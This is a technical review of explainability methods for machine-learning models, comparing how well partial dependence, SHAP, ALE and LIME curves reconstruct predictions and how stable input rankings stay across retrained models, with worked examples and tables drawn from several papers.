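A sufficient set of inputs has to guarantee a prediction. A looser test of an explanation is whether somebody could use it to reproduce the model's predictions approximately, over a whole data set. Partial dependence and SHAP can both take this test, because each can supply one curve per input:

1. Turn the method's output into one curve for each input, and shift every curve so that it averages zero over the data.
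2. For a new row, read each curve at the row's value of that input.
3. Add the readings to the model's average prediction.
4. Compare these sums with the model's actual predictions, for example by R².

R² is 1 if the sums match the predictions exactly, 0 if they do only as well as always predicting the average prediction, and negative if they do worse.

Partial dependence supplies the curves directly. With SHAP, rows with the same value of an input can have different SHAP values, so the analyst has to average them to get a curve. In the model f = 2a + b + 4ab, the SHAP value of a at a = 1 is 1.5 when b = 0 and 2.5 when b = 1, so the average is 2. The centred partial dependence curve also equals 2 there. With either method, adding the curves for a and b to the mean prediction of 2.5 gives −1, 2, 3 and 6 for predictions of 0, 1, 2 and 7. Every sum is off by 1 because curves of single inputs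 can't represent the interaction, and R² is 0.86.

### Five data sets in 2018

Lundberg and Lee had suggested viewing an explanation as itself a model. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) scored explanations as models in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on data about bicycle rentals, loans, telescope signals (the Magic data set), pneumonia patients and consumer credit. To get a SHAP curve, they averaged the SHAP values at each distinct value of an input.

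An early version of the paper reports the root mean squared error between the sums and the network's output. Partial dependence had the lower error on the loan data (3.85 against 4.83), and SHAP had the lower error on Magic (2.15 against 3.17). The two methods' errors were nearly equal on the other three data sets.

The later version leaves out that comparison and scores the sums against the real outcomes instead. For the three classification tasks it uses AUC, the percentage of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which a model gives the positive case the higher score.

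| Data set | Measure | Network | Additive model fitted to the network | Partial dependence | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Error | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Loans | Error | 1.91 | 2.35 | 4.31 | 5.10 |
| Magic | AUC | 94.06 | 90.75 | 82.78 | 88.98 |
| Pneumonia | AUC | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.15 | 82.31 |
| Credit | AUC | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.47 | 79.36 |

The two versions are consistent. On the loan data, the network's predictions have an error of 1.91 against the outcomes, and the partial dependence sums have an error of 3.85 against the network's predictions. If these errors are unrelated, their squares add, so the sums should have an error of 4.30 against the outcomes, almost exactly the 4.31 in the table. The same calculation for SHAP gives 5.19, close to the table's 5.10.

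Both methods do poorly on the loan data, and interactions can't be the main reason, because an additive model, which also sums one curve per input, had an error of only 2.35 when fitted directly to the network's output. Even a linear model with few inputs had a lower error than either method, at 3.45. Which method does better also depends on the network. When Tan and colleagues used a network with only eight hidden units on the loan data, SHAP had a slightly lower error than partial dependence, at 2.87 against 3.00.

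The paper's formula may have hurt partial dependence by centring each curve on its average over the input's distinct values rather than over the rows. In the additive model A + 3B, where B is 1 in 5% of rows, this would make every sum 1.35 too low even though both curves have exactly the right shape. This constant error raises the root mean squared error but leaves AUC unchanged.

Tan and colleagues also added up each row's SHAP values without averaging them into curves, and got errors of 0.37 on the bicycle data and 1.99 on the loans, about the same as the network's. We can learn little about SHAP from this, because local accuracy forces a row's values to add up to its prediction. Any other way of dividing the prediction among the inputs would have given about the same errors.

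### The best possible sum when inputs are independent

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that no set of curves can beat partial dependence at this test if the inputs are independent. The proof compares the model with a rival that is a constant plus any function of each input:

1. Split the model into its average prediction, its main effects and its interactions. The main effects are the centred partial dependence curves.
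2. The gap between the model and the rival is then a constant, plus one function of each input, plus the interactions.
3. An interaction averages to zero when one of its inputs is fixed and the others vary. It still averages to zero after being multiplied by any function of the fixed input, so the interactions are uncorrelated with everything else in the gap.
4. The mean squared gap is therefore the variance of the interactions plus the mean square of the rest. The rival can't change the variance of the interactions, and it makes the rest zero only by using the partial dependence curves.

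The highest possible R² is the share of the model's variance that does not come from interactions. That share is 0.92 for Friedman's formula, 0.5 for the switching model, and 1/17 for x₃ + 4x₁x₂.

Rescaling the partial dependence curves can't improve the predictions either, since the rescaled curves are another set of competing curves. SHAP can at best equal partial dependence, because with independent inputs its averaged values follow the partial dependence curve, apart from any noise the averaging didn't remove.

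Step 3 fails when inputs are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ usually have the same sign and similar sizes, x₁x₂ rises and falls with x₁², so a curve for x₁ alone can reproduce part of the interaction. The partial dependence curve may then no longer be the best one.

### Thirteen real data sets and four kinds of model

Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real data sets, with 270 to 8,192 rows and 5 to 57 input columns, and on 9 synthetic designs. On each they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which predict from a row's similarity to certain training rows. They repeated this over 20 random splits, each time using three quarters of the rows to train the models and compute the curves, and the rest to score the curves.

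Few rows share exactly the same value of a continuous input, so they averaged the SHAP values in bins:

1. Divide the training rows into 20 groups of about equal size, from the lowest values of the input to the highest.
2. Average the input's values and its SHAP values within each group, which gives one point per group.
3. Join the points with straight lines, and extend the curve flat beyond the first and last points.
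4. Shift the curve so that it averages zero.

If the model treats the input additively, its SHAP values already lie on a single curve, as Mayer showed for boosted trees, so binning only loses some detail. Otherwise, binning averages away the vertical scatter. Selbæk and Hammer did not test other numbers of bins, which they name as the most obvious gap in their study.

They scored every set of curves in two forms. The unfitted form adds the curves as they are and adjusts only the overall level. The refitted form uses least squares to choose one multiplier per curve, which can stretch, shrink or flip the curve but not otherwise change its shape. They ruled out combining the curves with a more flexible model, because it could learn things about the data that the curves don't contain.

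| R² on held-out rows | Partial dependence | ALE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfitted | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.540 |
| Refitted | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.762 |

These are averages over the real data sets and the four kinds of model. SHAP's unfitted curves led partial dependence by 0.096 and were ahead on 12 of the 13 data sets. As the proof predicts, SHAP trailed on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. The small deficit suggests that estimation noise matters little.

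After refitting, SHAP's lead on the real data fell to 0.018, less than a fifth of what it was. Most of the original gap therefore came from the heights of the partial dependence curves, which one multiplier per curve can correct. For the neural networks alone, the refitted scores were 0.837 for SHAP and 0.816 for partial dependence.

The gap is also small when the sums are used to predict the real outcomes. The unfitted sums had an average AUC of 0.895 for SHAP and 0.890 for partial dependence, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted to the outcomes and 0.917 for the original models.

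The score depends on the content of the curves. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each curve, so that the same heights were attached to the wrong input values, R² dropped to −0.654 for partial dependence and −0.416 for SHAP. They then tested whether six measures of explanation quality could tell an intact explanation from a damaged one. Their own measure rated the intact explanation better 97% of the time. Two measures that favor explanations concentrating credit on a few inputs rated the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time.

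Excluding one telescope data set favours partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer removed it because the partial dependence curves for one support vector machine were so far off that they dominated every average. It is apparently the same Magic data on which partial dependence did badly in 2018. They acknowledge that removing it discards the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

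### How correlation distorts the height of a curve

If refitting can't help when inputs are independent, any real gain is a sign that the inputs are correlated. To check this, Selbæk and Hammer generated 2,000 rows of eight normally distributed inputs, with the same correlation between every pair. The formula for the output combined an additive part with three products of two inputs. The table shows the relative gain in R², in percent, from refitting the partial dependence curves.

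| Correlation | Neural network | Support vector machine | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.85 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

The ranges in the first row cover five designs, in which interactions made up from none to three quarters of the signal. With interactions alone, refitting the curves produced no gain, however strong the interactions were. At a correlation of 0.85, the unfitted curves reproduced 0.54 of the variance of the network's predictions on average, and refitting added 0.27.

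All four kinds of model learned from the same data, so the difference between 59% and 3.9% must come from the models. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that off-data evaluation is the cause. The leaf values a tree ensemble learned in training limit its predictions off the data, but a network's predictions there can be far too high or too low, which distorts the height of its partial dependence curves. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the constructed network with strongly correlated inputs, whose partial dependence score was wrong for the same reason.

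On the real data sets, refitting the curves raised the partial dependence score from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. This doesn't support their conclusion that, at the correlations typical of real data, leaving the curves unfitted lowers R² by only 1% to 2%. Either real inputs are more strongly related than a correlation of 0.3, or their relationships reduce the score more than the equal correlations in the synthetic data do.

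Refitting multiplies each input's partial dependence score by the size of its multiplier, so it can change the ranking if correlation inflates some curves more than others, but not if it inflates them all by the same factor. Selbæk and Hammer report only the overall gain, not the multipliers for individual inputs that would show whether the inflation is uneven.

A multiplier can even be negative. In the four-point model x₁ − 4x₁x₂², the predictions on the data equal x₁, but the partial dependence curve of x₁ is −x₁ and that of x₂ is flat. The unfitted sum is therefore −x₁, the opposite of the predictions, and scores −3. Refitting gives x₁ a multiplier of −1 and raises the score to 1. The SHAP curves are flat for both inputs, because the SHAP values of x₁ are all zero and those of x₂ cancel when averaged, so they score 0 with or without refitting. SHAP therefore scores higher than partial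 dependence without refitting and lower with it, although only partial dependence ranks x₁ first.

### What averaging SHAP values picks up

Each point on a partial dependence curve averages over all the rows, while each point on a binned SHAP curve averages over only the rows in that bin. If the inputs are correlated, the other inputs also differ from bin to bin, and they can affect the SHAP curve.

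Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, write the average SHAP curve as the input's main effect plus the average of its shares of the interactions. They fitted smooth curves to SHAP values instead of using bins, but the effect is the same. One of their examples is a network with ten hidden units, trained on 500 rows of

Y = 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ > 0, and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, plus noise.

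With x₁ and x₃ independent, the network had an R² of 0.94 on new data. When x₁ was instead a noisy copy of x₃, R² barely changed, at 0.92. The network's ICE curves then extended into regions without data, unlike the curves fitted to the SHAP values, although computing those values could still involve querying the network there.

For this formula, the partial dependence curve of x₁ is flat, because half of the rows have a slope of 3 and half a slope of −3. But if x₁ nearly equals x₃, the interaction is nearly 3|x₁|, and SHAP gives half of it to each input, so the SHAP curve of x₁ is a V with slopes of about −1.5 and 1.5. Adding the two inputs' SHAP curves recovers almost the whole formula, while adding their partial dependence curves recovers only x₃.

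The advantage can be calculated exactly for f = x₁x₂ when both inputs are normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The marginal SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ are both ½(x₁x₂ − 0.9). The average of x₂ among rows with a given x₁ is 0.9x₁, so the SHAP curve of x₁ is 0.45(x₁² − 1).

| Curves for f = x₁x₂ | Curve of each input | R² unfitted | R² refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
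| ALE | 0.45(x² − 1) | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Average SHAP values | 0.45(x² − 1) | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Average predictions | 0.9(x² − 1) | 0.34 | 0.989 |

No additive function of the two inputs can do better than 0.989. The model consists entirely of an interaction, yet the summed SHAP curves reproduce its predictions on the data almost perfectly, because x₁x₂ is close to ½(x₁² + x₂²) whenever the inputs are close to each other. But the curves don't show that changing x₁ while x₂ stays the same moves the prediction along a straight line with slope x₂.

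#### The control

Selbæk and Hammer recognised that averaging within bins could favour SHAP, so they ran a control that used no explanation method. They averaged the model's own predictions within the same 20 bins, added the resulting curves and refitted the multipliers. The comparison would have been unfair without refitting, because each input's curve of average predictions includes the full effect of all the inputs correlated with it, so adding the curves counts the shared effects repeatedly.

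| Refitted R² | Neural networks | Average over the four kinds of model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.837 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.816 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.816 | 0.805 |
| Binned predictions, no explanation | 0.788 | 0.781 |

The control scored lower than all three methods for every kind of model, so Selbæk and Hammer conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its values and not from the binning. The control shows that SHAP curves contain something that averaged predictions don't, but it doesn't show why SHAP beats partial dependence. In the product example, the control ties with SHAP, and SHAP's entire lead over partial dependence comes from averaging over correlated rows. On real data, SHAP's lead could come from both its values and the binning, and the control can't separate the two effects.

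Little of the refitted score depends on an explanation. For the networks, curves built without any explanation score 0.788. Partial dependence adds 0.028 to that, and SHAP adds another 0.021.

A more direct control would be to compute the SHAP values for rows whose columns have been shuffled independently, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues do for a different purpose, and then bin those values. The shuffling would remove correlations between columns, so the binned values could not reflect them. In the product example, the SHAP curves would become flat, like those of partial dependence.

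A second control compared marginal SHAP with a conditional variant that is available only for tree models. The refitted scores differed by 0.0003 on average, which rules out the choice of variant as an explanation for the tree results, but it could still explain the network results.

### An additive model as a yardstick

A low score can mean that the curves are poor or that the model has strong interactions, which no curves could reproduce. Fitting an additive model to the same data helps to distinguish these causes. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) propose this as a check on SHAP. They say that SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on a data set if an additive model matches the network's accuracy there, and that analysts should be wary otherwise.

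On the bicycle data, the network left 6.6% of the variance in rentals unexplained, an additive model left 17.4%, and an additive model with a few low-order interactions left 6.2%. On the forest cover data, accuracy was 80.4% for the network, 72.4% for the additive model and 82.2% for the additive model with interactions. By this check, single-input curves are not enough for either data set. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that adding pairwise interactions to their additive approximation of the bicycle network reduced its error from 0.98 to 0.60.

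A high score on the check is less informative when inputs are correlated. Enouen and Liu use conditional SHAP, where correlation alone creates interaction terms. Suppose the model is f = x₁ and ignores a second input, x₂, that has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The single-input components are x₁ and 0.9x₂, which count the shared information twice. The decomposition corrects this with an interaction of −0.9x₂, which SHAP splits between the inputs. They call such terms redundant and those that come from the combined effect of inputs synergistic, and prove that the two can't be distinguished from SHAP values.

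An additive model fits f = x₁ perfectly, so f passes the check, but conditional SHAP still gives credit to the input that f ignores. Enouen and Liu prove that when inputs are correlated, the additive models are a larger class than the models for which SHAP has no interaction terms.

### From good curves to good rankings

A better reconstruction doesn't imply a better ranking. In the model x₃ + 4x₁x₂, the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ average out to flat curves, so both methods reproduce only x₃ and score 1/17. Yet SHAP ranks x₃ last and partial dependence ranks it first. SHAP ranks inputs by their average absolute SHAP value across rows, which the reconstruction test doesn't measure because positive and negative values cancel in the curves.

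The reconstruction can also get worse while the ranking stays the same, as when halving every curve of an additive model lowers R² from 1 to 0.75. Selbæk and Hammer note that partial dependence and ALE can similarly agree on importance while giving different curves.

Correlated inputs weaken the link further, because the score hardly depends on which of two similar inputs gets the credit. For f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, the binned conditional SHAP curves are 0.595x₁ and 0.45x₂. Their sum has an R² of 0.96, although x₂ has no effect on the model.

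Tan and colleagues saw credit spread like this in a trained network. They doubled the number of bicycle rentals in the data wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, and retrained the network. The temperature curve of their additive explanation showed a bump in that range, as it should. The curve for how warm it feels also showed a bump, although they had not used that input to make the change. Its correlation with temperature is 0.988. When they made a similar change based on humidity, an unrelated input, it appeared only in the humidity curve.

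With independent inputs, however, a high R² for the partial dependence sum limits how much the two methods' rankings can differ. In that case, 1 − R² is the interactions' share of the variance. SHAP adds at most half of that share to the inputs' total squared score, because every interaction involves at least two inputs. If the partial dependence sum has an R² of 0.95, the squared root mean square SHAP scores exceed the squared partial dependence scores by at most 2.5% of the model's variance in total. The two methods can then rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' scores are already close. For Friedman's formula, where R² is 0.92, the difference can be at most 3.8%. It is exactly 3.8% because the formula's only interaction involves two inputs.

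People also rank inputs by looking at the curves, without calculating a score. Tan and colleagues showed participants with some machine-learning training an approximation of the bicycle network, either as five curves or as a decision tree. With the curves, 75% named the two most important inputs in the right order and 45% ranked all five correctly. With the tree, the figures were 58% and 0%. This part of the study had only 24 participants, and the researchers based the correct order partly on the sizes of the curves, which favored the group that saw them.

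## Rankings on real data sets and after retraining

Ranking one trained model's inputs in two ways and comparing the lists is a more direct test than rebuilding predictions. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) did this on five tabular data sets, ranking inputs by the mean absolute size of their main effects and by their global SHAP scores. Both lists use the same statistic, so it can't cause a difference between them.

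On each data set they trained a neural network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and boosted trees using XGBoost. They explained the network with Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, and the trees with TreeSHAP.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For n inputs it equals 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank.

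| Data set | Inputs | Trees, TreeSHAP | Network, Kernel SHAP | Network, Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 8 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| California housing | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Electrical grid | 12 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean | | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With eight inputs, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers its correlation with the original ranking by 0.024. So on the housing and diabetes data, the two rankings in each pair differ by one such swap.

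### One input out of place

The correlations are lowest for the bicycle data. The table shows each input's percentage of the total score for the neural network. Ferrere and colleagues number the inputs, and the names in the table are correct only if the numbers follow the order in which they list the inputs.

| Input | Main effect | Kernel SHAP | Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 50.6 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
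| Day of the week | 2.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Holiday | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Season | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Felt temperature | 22.7 | 20.5 | 17.1 |
| Humidity | 12.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Wind speed | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Weather | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The day of the week ranks sixth by main effect and third by both SHAP estimates. The main effects and Kernel SHAP put the other seven inputs in the same order. In the boosted trees, the day of the week moves from seventh to third, and the other seven again keep their order.

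The likely cause is the interaction that Laberge and colleagues found in their bicycle models, where the type of day mainly affects which hours are busy. SHAP adds half of that interaction to the small main effect of the type of day. The other half mostly cancels against the hour's much larger main effect, so it hardly raises the hour's score.

The electrical grid data have a lower correlation than most because many of the network's inputs have similar main effects. The twelve inputs fall into three groups of four, with main effects of about 13%, 11–12% and under 0.5% per input. Both SHAP estimates put the groups in the same order as the main effects do, but the order within a group is uninformative. If that order were completely random, the expected correlation would be 0.895, and the observed correlations are 0.888 and 0.895.

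Rank correlation can also hide large differences in the inputs' shares of the total. In the housing network, Kernel SHAP raises the share for average number of rooms from 2.9% to 9.9%, but the input moves up only one place. Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP rank all eight housing inputs identically, although income's share is 19.5% in one and 11.3% in the other.

Across the five networks, main effects and Kernel SHAP order 20 of the 241 pairs of inputs (8%) differently. Half of those 20 pairs are near-ties in the grid data.

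### Why these are not partial dependence rankings

Ferrere and colleagues' main effects match centred partial dependence curves when the inputs are independent or the model is additive, but can otherwise be very different. Their decomposition requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs, so the main effects include everything about the predictions on the data that one-input curves could capture.

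In the earlier example, f = x₁x₂ with two standard normal inputs that have a correlation of 0.9, the partial dependence curves are flat. With two inputs, the main effects in the new decomposition add up to the best additive approximation of the model, which here is 0.497(x₁² − 1) + 0.497(x₂² − 1). Each main effect has a standard deviation of 0.70, close to the root mean square SHAP score of 0.67, while the partial dependence score is 0. Because the new main effects can match SHAP closely when partial dependence does not, the high correlations in the table may overstate how well partial dependence would match SHAP on correlated data.

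The calculation also differs in where it queries the model:

1. Rescale every input to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate how densely the data cover each input, and each pair of inputs if the fit is to include interactions.
3. Build a set of polynomial curves and surfaces, each divided by the estimated density. The division is what keeps the interactions uncorrelated with the main effects.
4. Find the weighted sum of these that best fits the model's predictions on the data rows.

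Every query is a row of the data, so the network is never evaluated off the data. Partial dependence can't avoid off-data points on the housing data, where the network's two highest-ranked inputs, latitude and longitude, are strongly correlated because California runs diagonally. For example, a house with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco would be in the Pacific.

Ferrere and colleagues also tested their method on a formula with known main effects, and all the methods they compared gave an unused input almost no credit. The inputs had correlations of only 0.17, too weak for the test to reveal much about this problem. On the real data, they approximated the housing and census networks with main effects alone, which reproduced 88% and 94% of the variance of the predictions. The bicycle network needed pairwise interactions to reach 91%.

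### Ranking inputs row by row

Real data have no correct ranking to compare with, so the networks that Koenen and Wright trained on known formulas are useful. Koenen and Wright test whether a method finds the relevant inputs in each row, which is harder than ranking inputs by global scores. In the model f = x₁ + 0.5x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, the SHAP value of x₁ is larger in magnitude than that of x₂ in only 70% of rows, because x₁ is sometimes close to its mean. The global SHAP score of x₁ is still always twice that of x₂.

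The row-by-row test favoured methods that SHAP is supposed to improve on. When the effects were linear, plain gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes with each input, separated relevant from irrelevant inputs almost perfectly. The gradient of a linear effect is its coefficient, which is the same in every row, while a SHAP value shrinks to zero as the input approaches its average. With nonlinear effects and plenty of training data, the best version of Deep SHAP did better than gradients. Gradients are also a poor guide to an input's share of a prediction. In the same study, their correlation with the true effects was around zero for continuous inputs.

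Koenen and Wright trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to the reference value each one uses for an input. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ has mean 0, x₂ has mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A method that measures effects from zero gives x₂ an average absolute attribution of 2.0, compared with 0.8 for x₁. SHAP measures from the average prediction and gives both 0.8, and partial dependence also scores them equally. So a disagreement with SHAP may come from the reference value rather than the network.

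### How often retraining changes the order

Retraining a network can change how the same method ranks its inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured this effect on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 cases. Several measurements are nearly duplicates, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei. They trained 50 XGBoost models with different random seeds, ranked the inputs of each by global SHAP score, and recorded the *flip rate* for each pair of inputs, which is how often their order reverses between training runs. A flip rate of 50% means that either input is equally likely to rank higher.

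| Pair of inputs | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

Published studies have reported the order within such pairs from a single model. A highly correlated pair can still have a stable order, though. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one clearly matters more.

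These rates include more than the randomness of training, because each seed also drew a new split into training and test rows. Of the 435 possible pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 102 when Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed. When they removed all random sampling from XGBoost's training, 50 seeds gave identical rankings. The rankings varied again when they trained on different subsets of the rows.

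#### Neural networks

Neural networks start from random weights, so retraining one on the same data gives a different network. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 networks on the breast cancer data and explained them with Kernel SHAP. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 380 (87%) had flip rates above 10%. The flip rate for worst perimeter and worst area was 40%, slightly lower than in the trees.

Some of this instability could be sampling error in Kernel SHAP, so they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background rows. With 50 background rows, 47 pairs flipped more than 10% of the time, and with 200 rows, 18 did. The average flip rate was 3% or less in this control and 28% across the trained networks, so nearly all of the instability came from differences between those networks.

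Retraining a network probably changes its ranking of inputs more than switching between main effects and SHAP does. Switching scores reversed 8% of pairs in the five networks of Ferrere and colleagues, while retraining reversed about 28% on the breast cancer data. But these figures come from different data sets, and the breast cancer data are an extreme case, with few rows and many near-duplicates. A fair comparison would retrain the five networks too.

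Caraker and colleagues found that 52 of 77 public data sets (68%) had at least one correlated pair of inputs with a flip rate above 10% in boosted trees. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest. Because one such pair is enough, and data sets with many inputs have thousands of pairs, a ranking can count as unstable even if the order of its top inputs never changes.

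### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it has no ties.

The theorem assumes that for two inputs A and B in the same correlated group, some trained model scores A above B and another scores B above A. This is called the Rashomon property, after a common name for situations in which many different models fit the data about equally well. A complete ranking must order A and B, and a stable one must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

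Stated this way, the theorem is nearly trivial, because one list can't match two lists that disagree. The important part is the argument that such models must exist. If inputs A and B play identical roles in the data, swapping their connections in a trained network produces another network that is exactly as accurate but has the scores for A and B swapped. A training procedure that treats inputs alike is equally likely to produce either network, so the flip rate is 50%, and any fixed order is wrong for half of the networks.

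Real inputs are rarely interchangeable. When two inputs are not, Caraker and colleagues approximate the flip rate as the probability that a standard normal variable is below −Δ/σ, where Δ is the gap between the two inputs' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives a flip rate of 44%. Flips almost disappear when Δ/σ is above 2.

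Correlation between inputs matters because it makes σ large. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.98, the mean squared difference between the predictions of the models 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ and 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ is only 1.4% of the predictions' variance. Training therefore only weakly favours one model over the other, yet the ratio of the marginal SHAP scores of x₁ and x₂ is 4 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 4 in the second.

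In the paper's set of real loan records, correlations were as high as 0.86 but no pairs were unstable, because the correlated inputs differed clearly in importance. The abstract's claim that no ranking can have all three properties when inputs are collinear is therefore too broad. It is unclear from the paper's simulations how large the difference must be for a stable ranking. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients 0.2 apart, the flip rate is 48% in one simulation and zero in another.

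The theorem applies to conditional SHAP too, because exchanging two interchangeable inputs also exchanges their conditional scores. But the flips matter less to an analyst who sees the scores as well as the ranks, because the scores show when two inputs are nearly tied. For the model f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.98 between x₁ and the unused x₂, the root mean square conditional scores are 0.53 for x₁ and 0.49 for x₂.

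### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), works like this:

1. Train several models, 25 by default, with different seeds.
2. Compute the global SHAP scores of each model.
3. Average each input's scores over the models.
4. For each pair, divide the average gap between the two scores by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, report a tie.

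Averaging a score over M models divides its variance by M, so the method can detect smaller gaps. To reduce a pair's flip rate to 5%, M must be about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)². That is 11 models when Δ/σ is 0.5, but 120 for the pair worst perimeter and worst area.

For this hardest pair, the flip rate stayed around 45% when averaging over up to ten models, fell to 30% with 25, and was zero with 50. The zero is weak evidence of a stable ranking because only 50 trained models were available. If the ensembles were drawn without repeats, every ensemble of 50 contained the same models and so gave the same ranking. The formula gives a flip rate of about 14% at 50 models.

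Averaging never settles the order of two interchangeable inputs. Their averages get closer together as M grows, but either one is still equally likely to come out ahead, so it is more useful to treat them as tied. Averaging helps when two inputs have a small but real difference.

The averaged ranking describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but explaining a decision by one deployed network requires that network's own scores, which are correct for it however unusual it is. One way to narrow this gap is to deploy a model that averages the networks' predictions. Partial dependence curves are averages of predictions, so the combined model's curve is the average of the networks' curves, and by the additivity axiom the same is true of marginal SHAP values. The ranking then describes the model in use, and it should vary less between retrainings because the combined model does.

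### Partial dependence after retraining

The theorem applies unchanged to partial dependence rankings, because the proof uses only a score for each input in each model. Swapping two interchangeable inputs also swaps their partial dependence curves. In the model wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, where both inputs have the same distribution, marginal SHAP and partial dependence both score the inputs in the ratio w to 1 − w, so a retraining that moves w past ½ reverses both rankings. Agreement between SHAP and partial dependence on one network is therefore no evidence that either ranking would stay the same after retraining.

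SHAP and partial dependence could differ in stability in networks with interactions, and the experiments don't show which would be more stable. Caraker and colleagues compared several importance methods on boosted trees trained on the breast cancer data, but they didn't include partial dependence or main effects. The share of unstable pairs, those with flip rates above 10%, was 41% for TreeSHAP, 91% for permutation importance, 92% for an approximation of SAGE (which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's accuracy among its inputs), and 94% for a method like Boruta (which compares inputs with shuffled copies). Of the 180 pairs that were unstable by TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable by permutation importance.

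Retraining a network could change its partial dependence ranking less or more than its SHAP ranking. Partial dependence has no sampling error when it uses all the rows, unlike Kernel SHAP, and it leaves out interactions, whose estimated size may vary between runs. But every query in the curve of a correlated input can be off the data, where the 100 networks that Hooker and Mentch trained differed most from one another. For strongly correlated inputs, these off-data queries seem likely to have the larger effect.

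The experiment would take little compute. With 30 inputs, 25 grid points and 200 rows, the partial dependence scores for one breast cancer network take 150,000 runs of the network, so scoring 20 retrained networks takes 3 million. The same runs would also show whether a group of near-duplicate inputs keeps its rank when its members swap ranks. In the model wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, for example, a partial dependence curve that moves both inputs together has a slope of 1 whatever w is.
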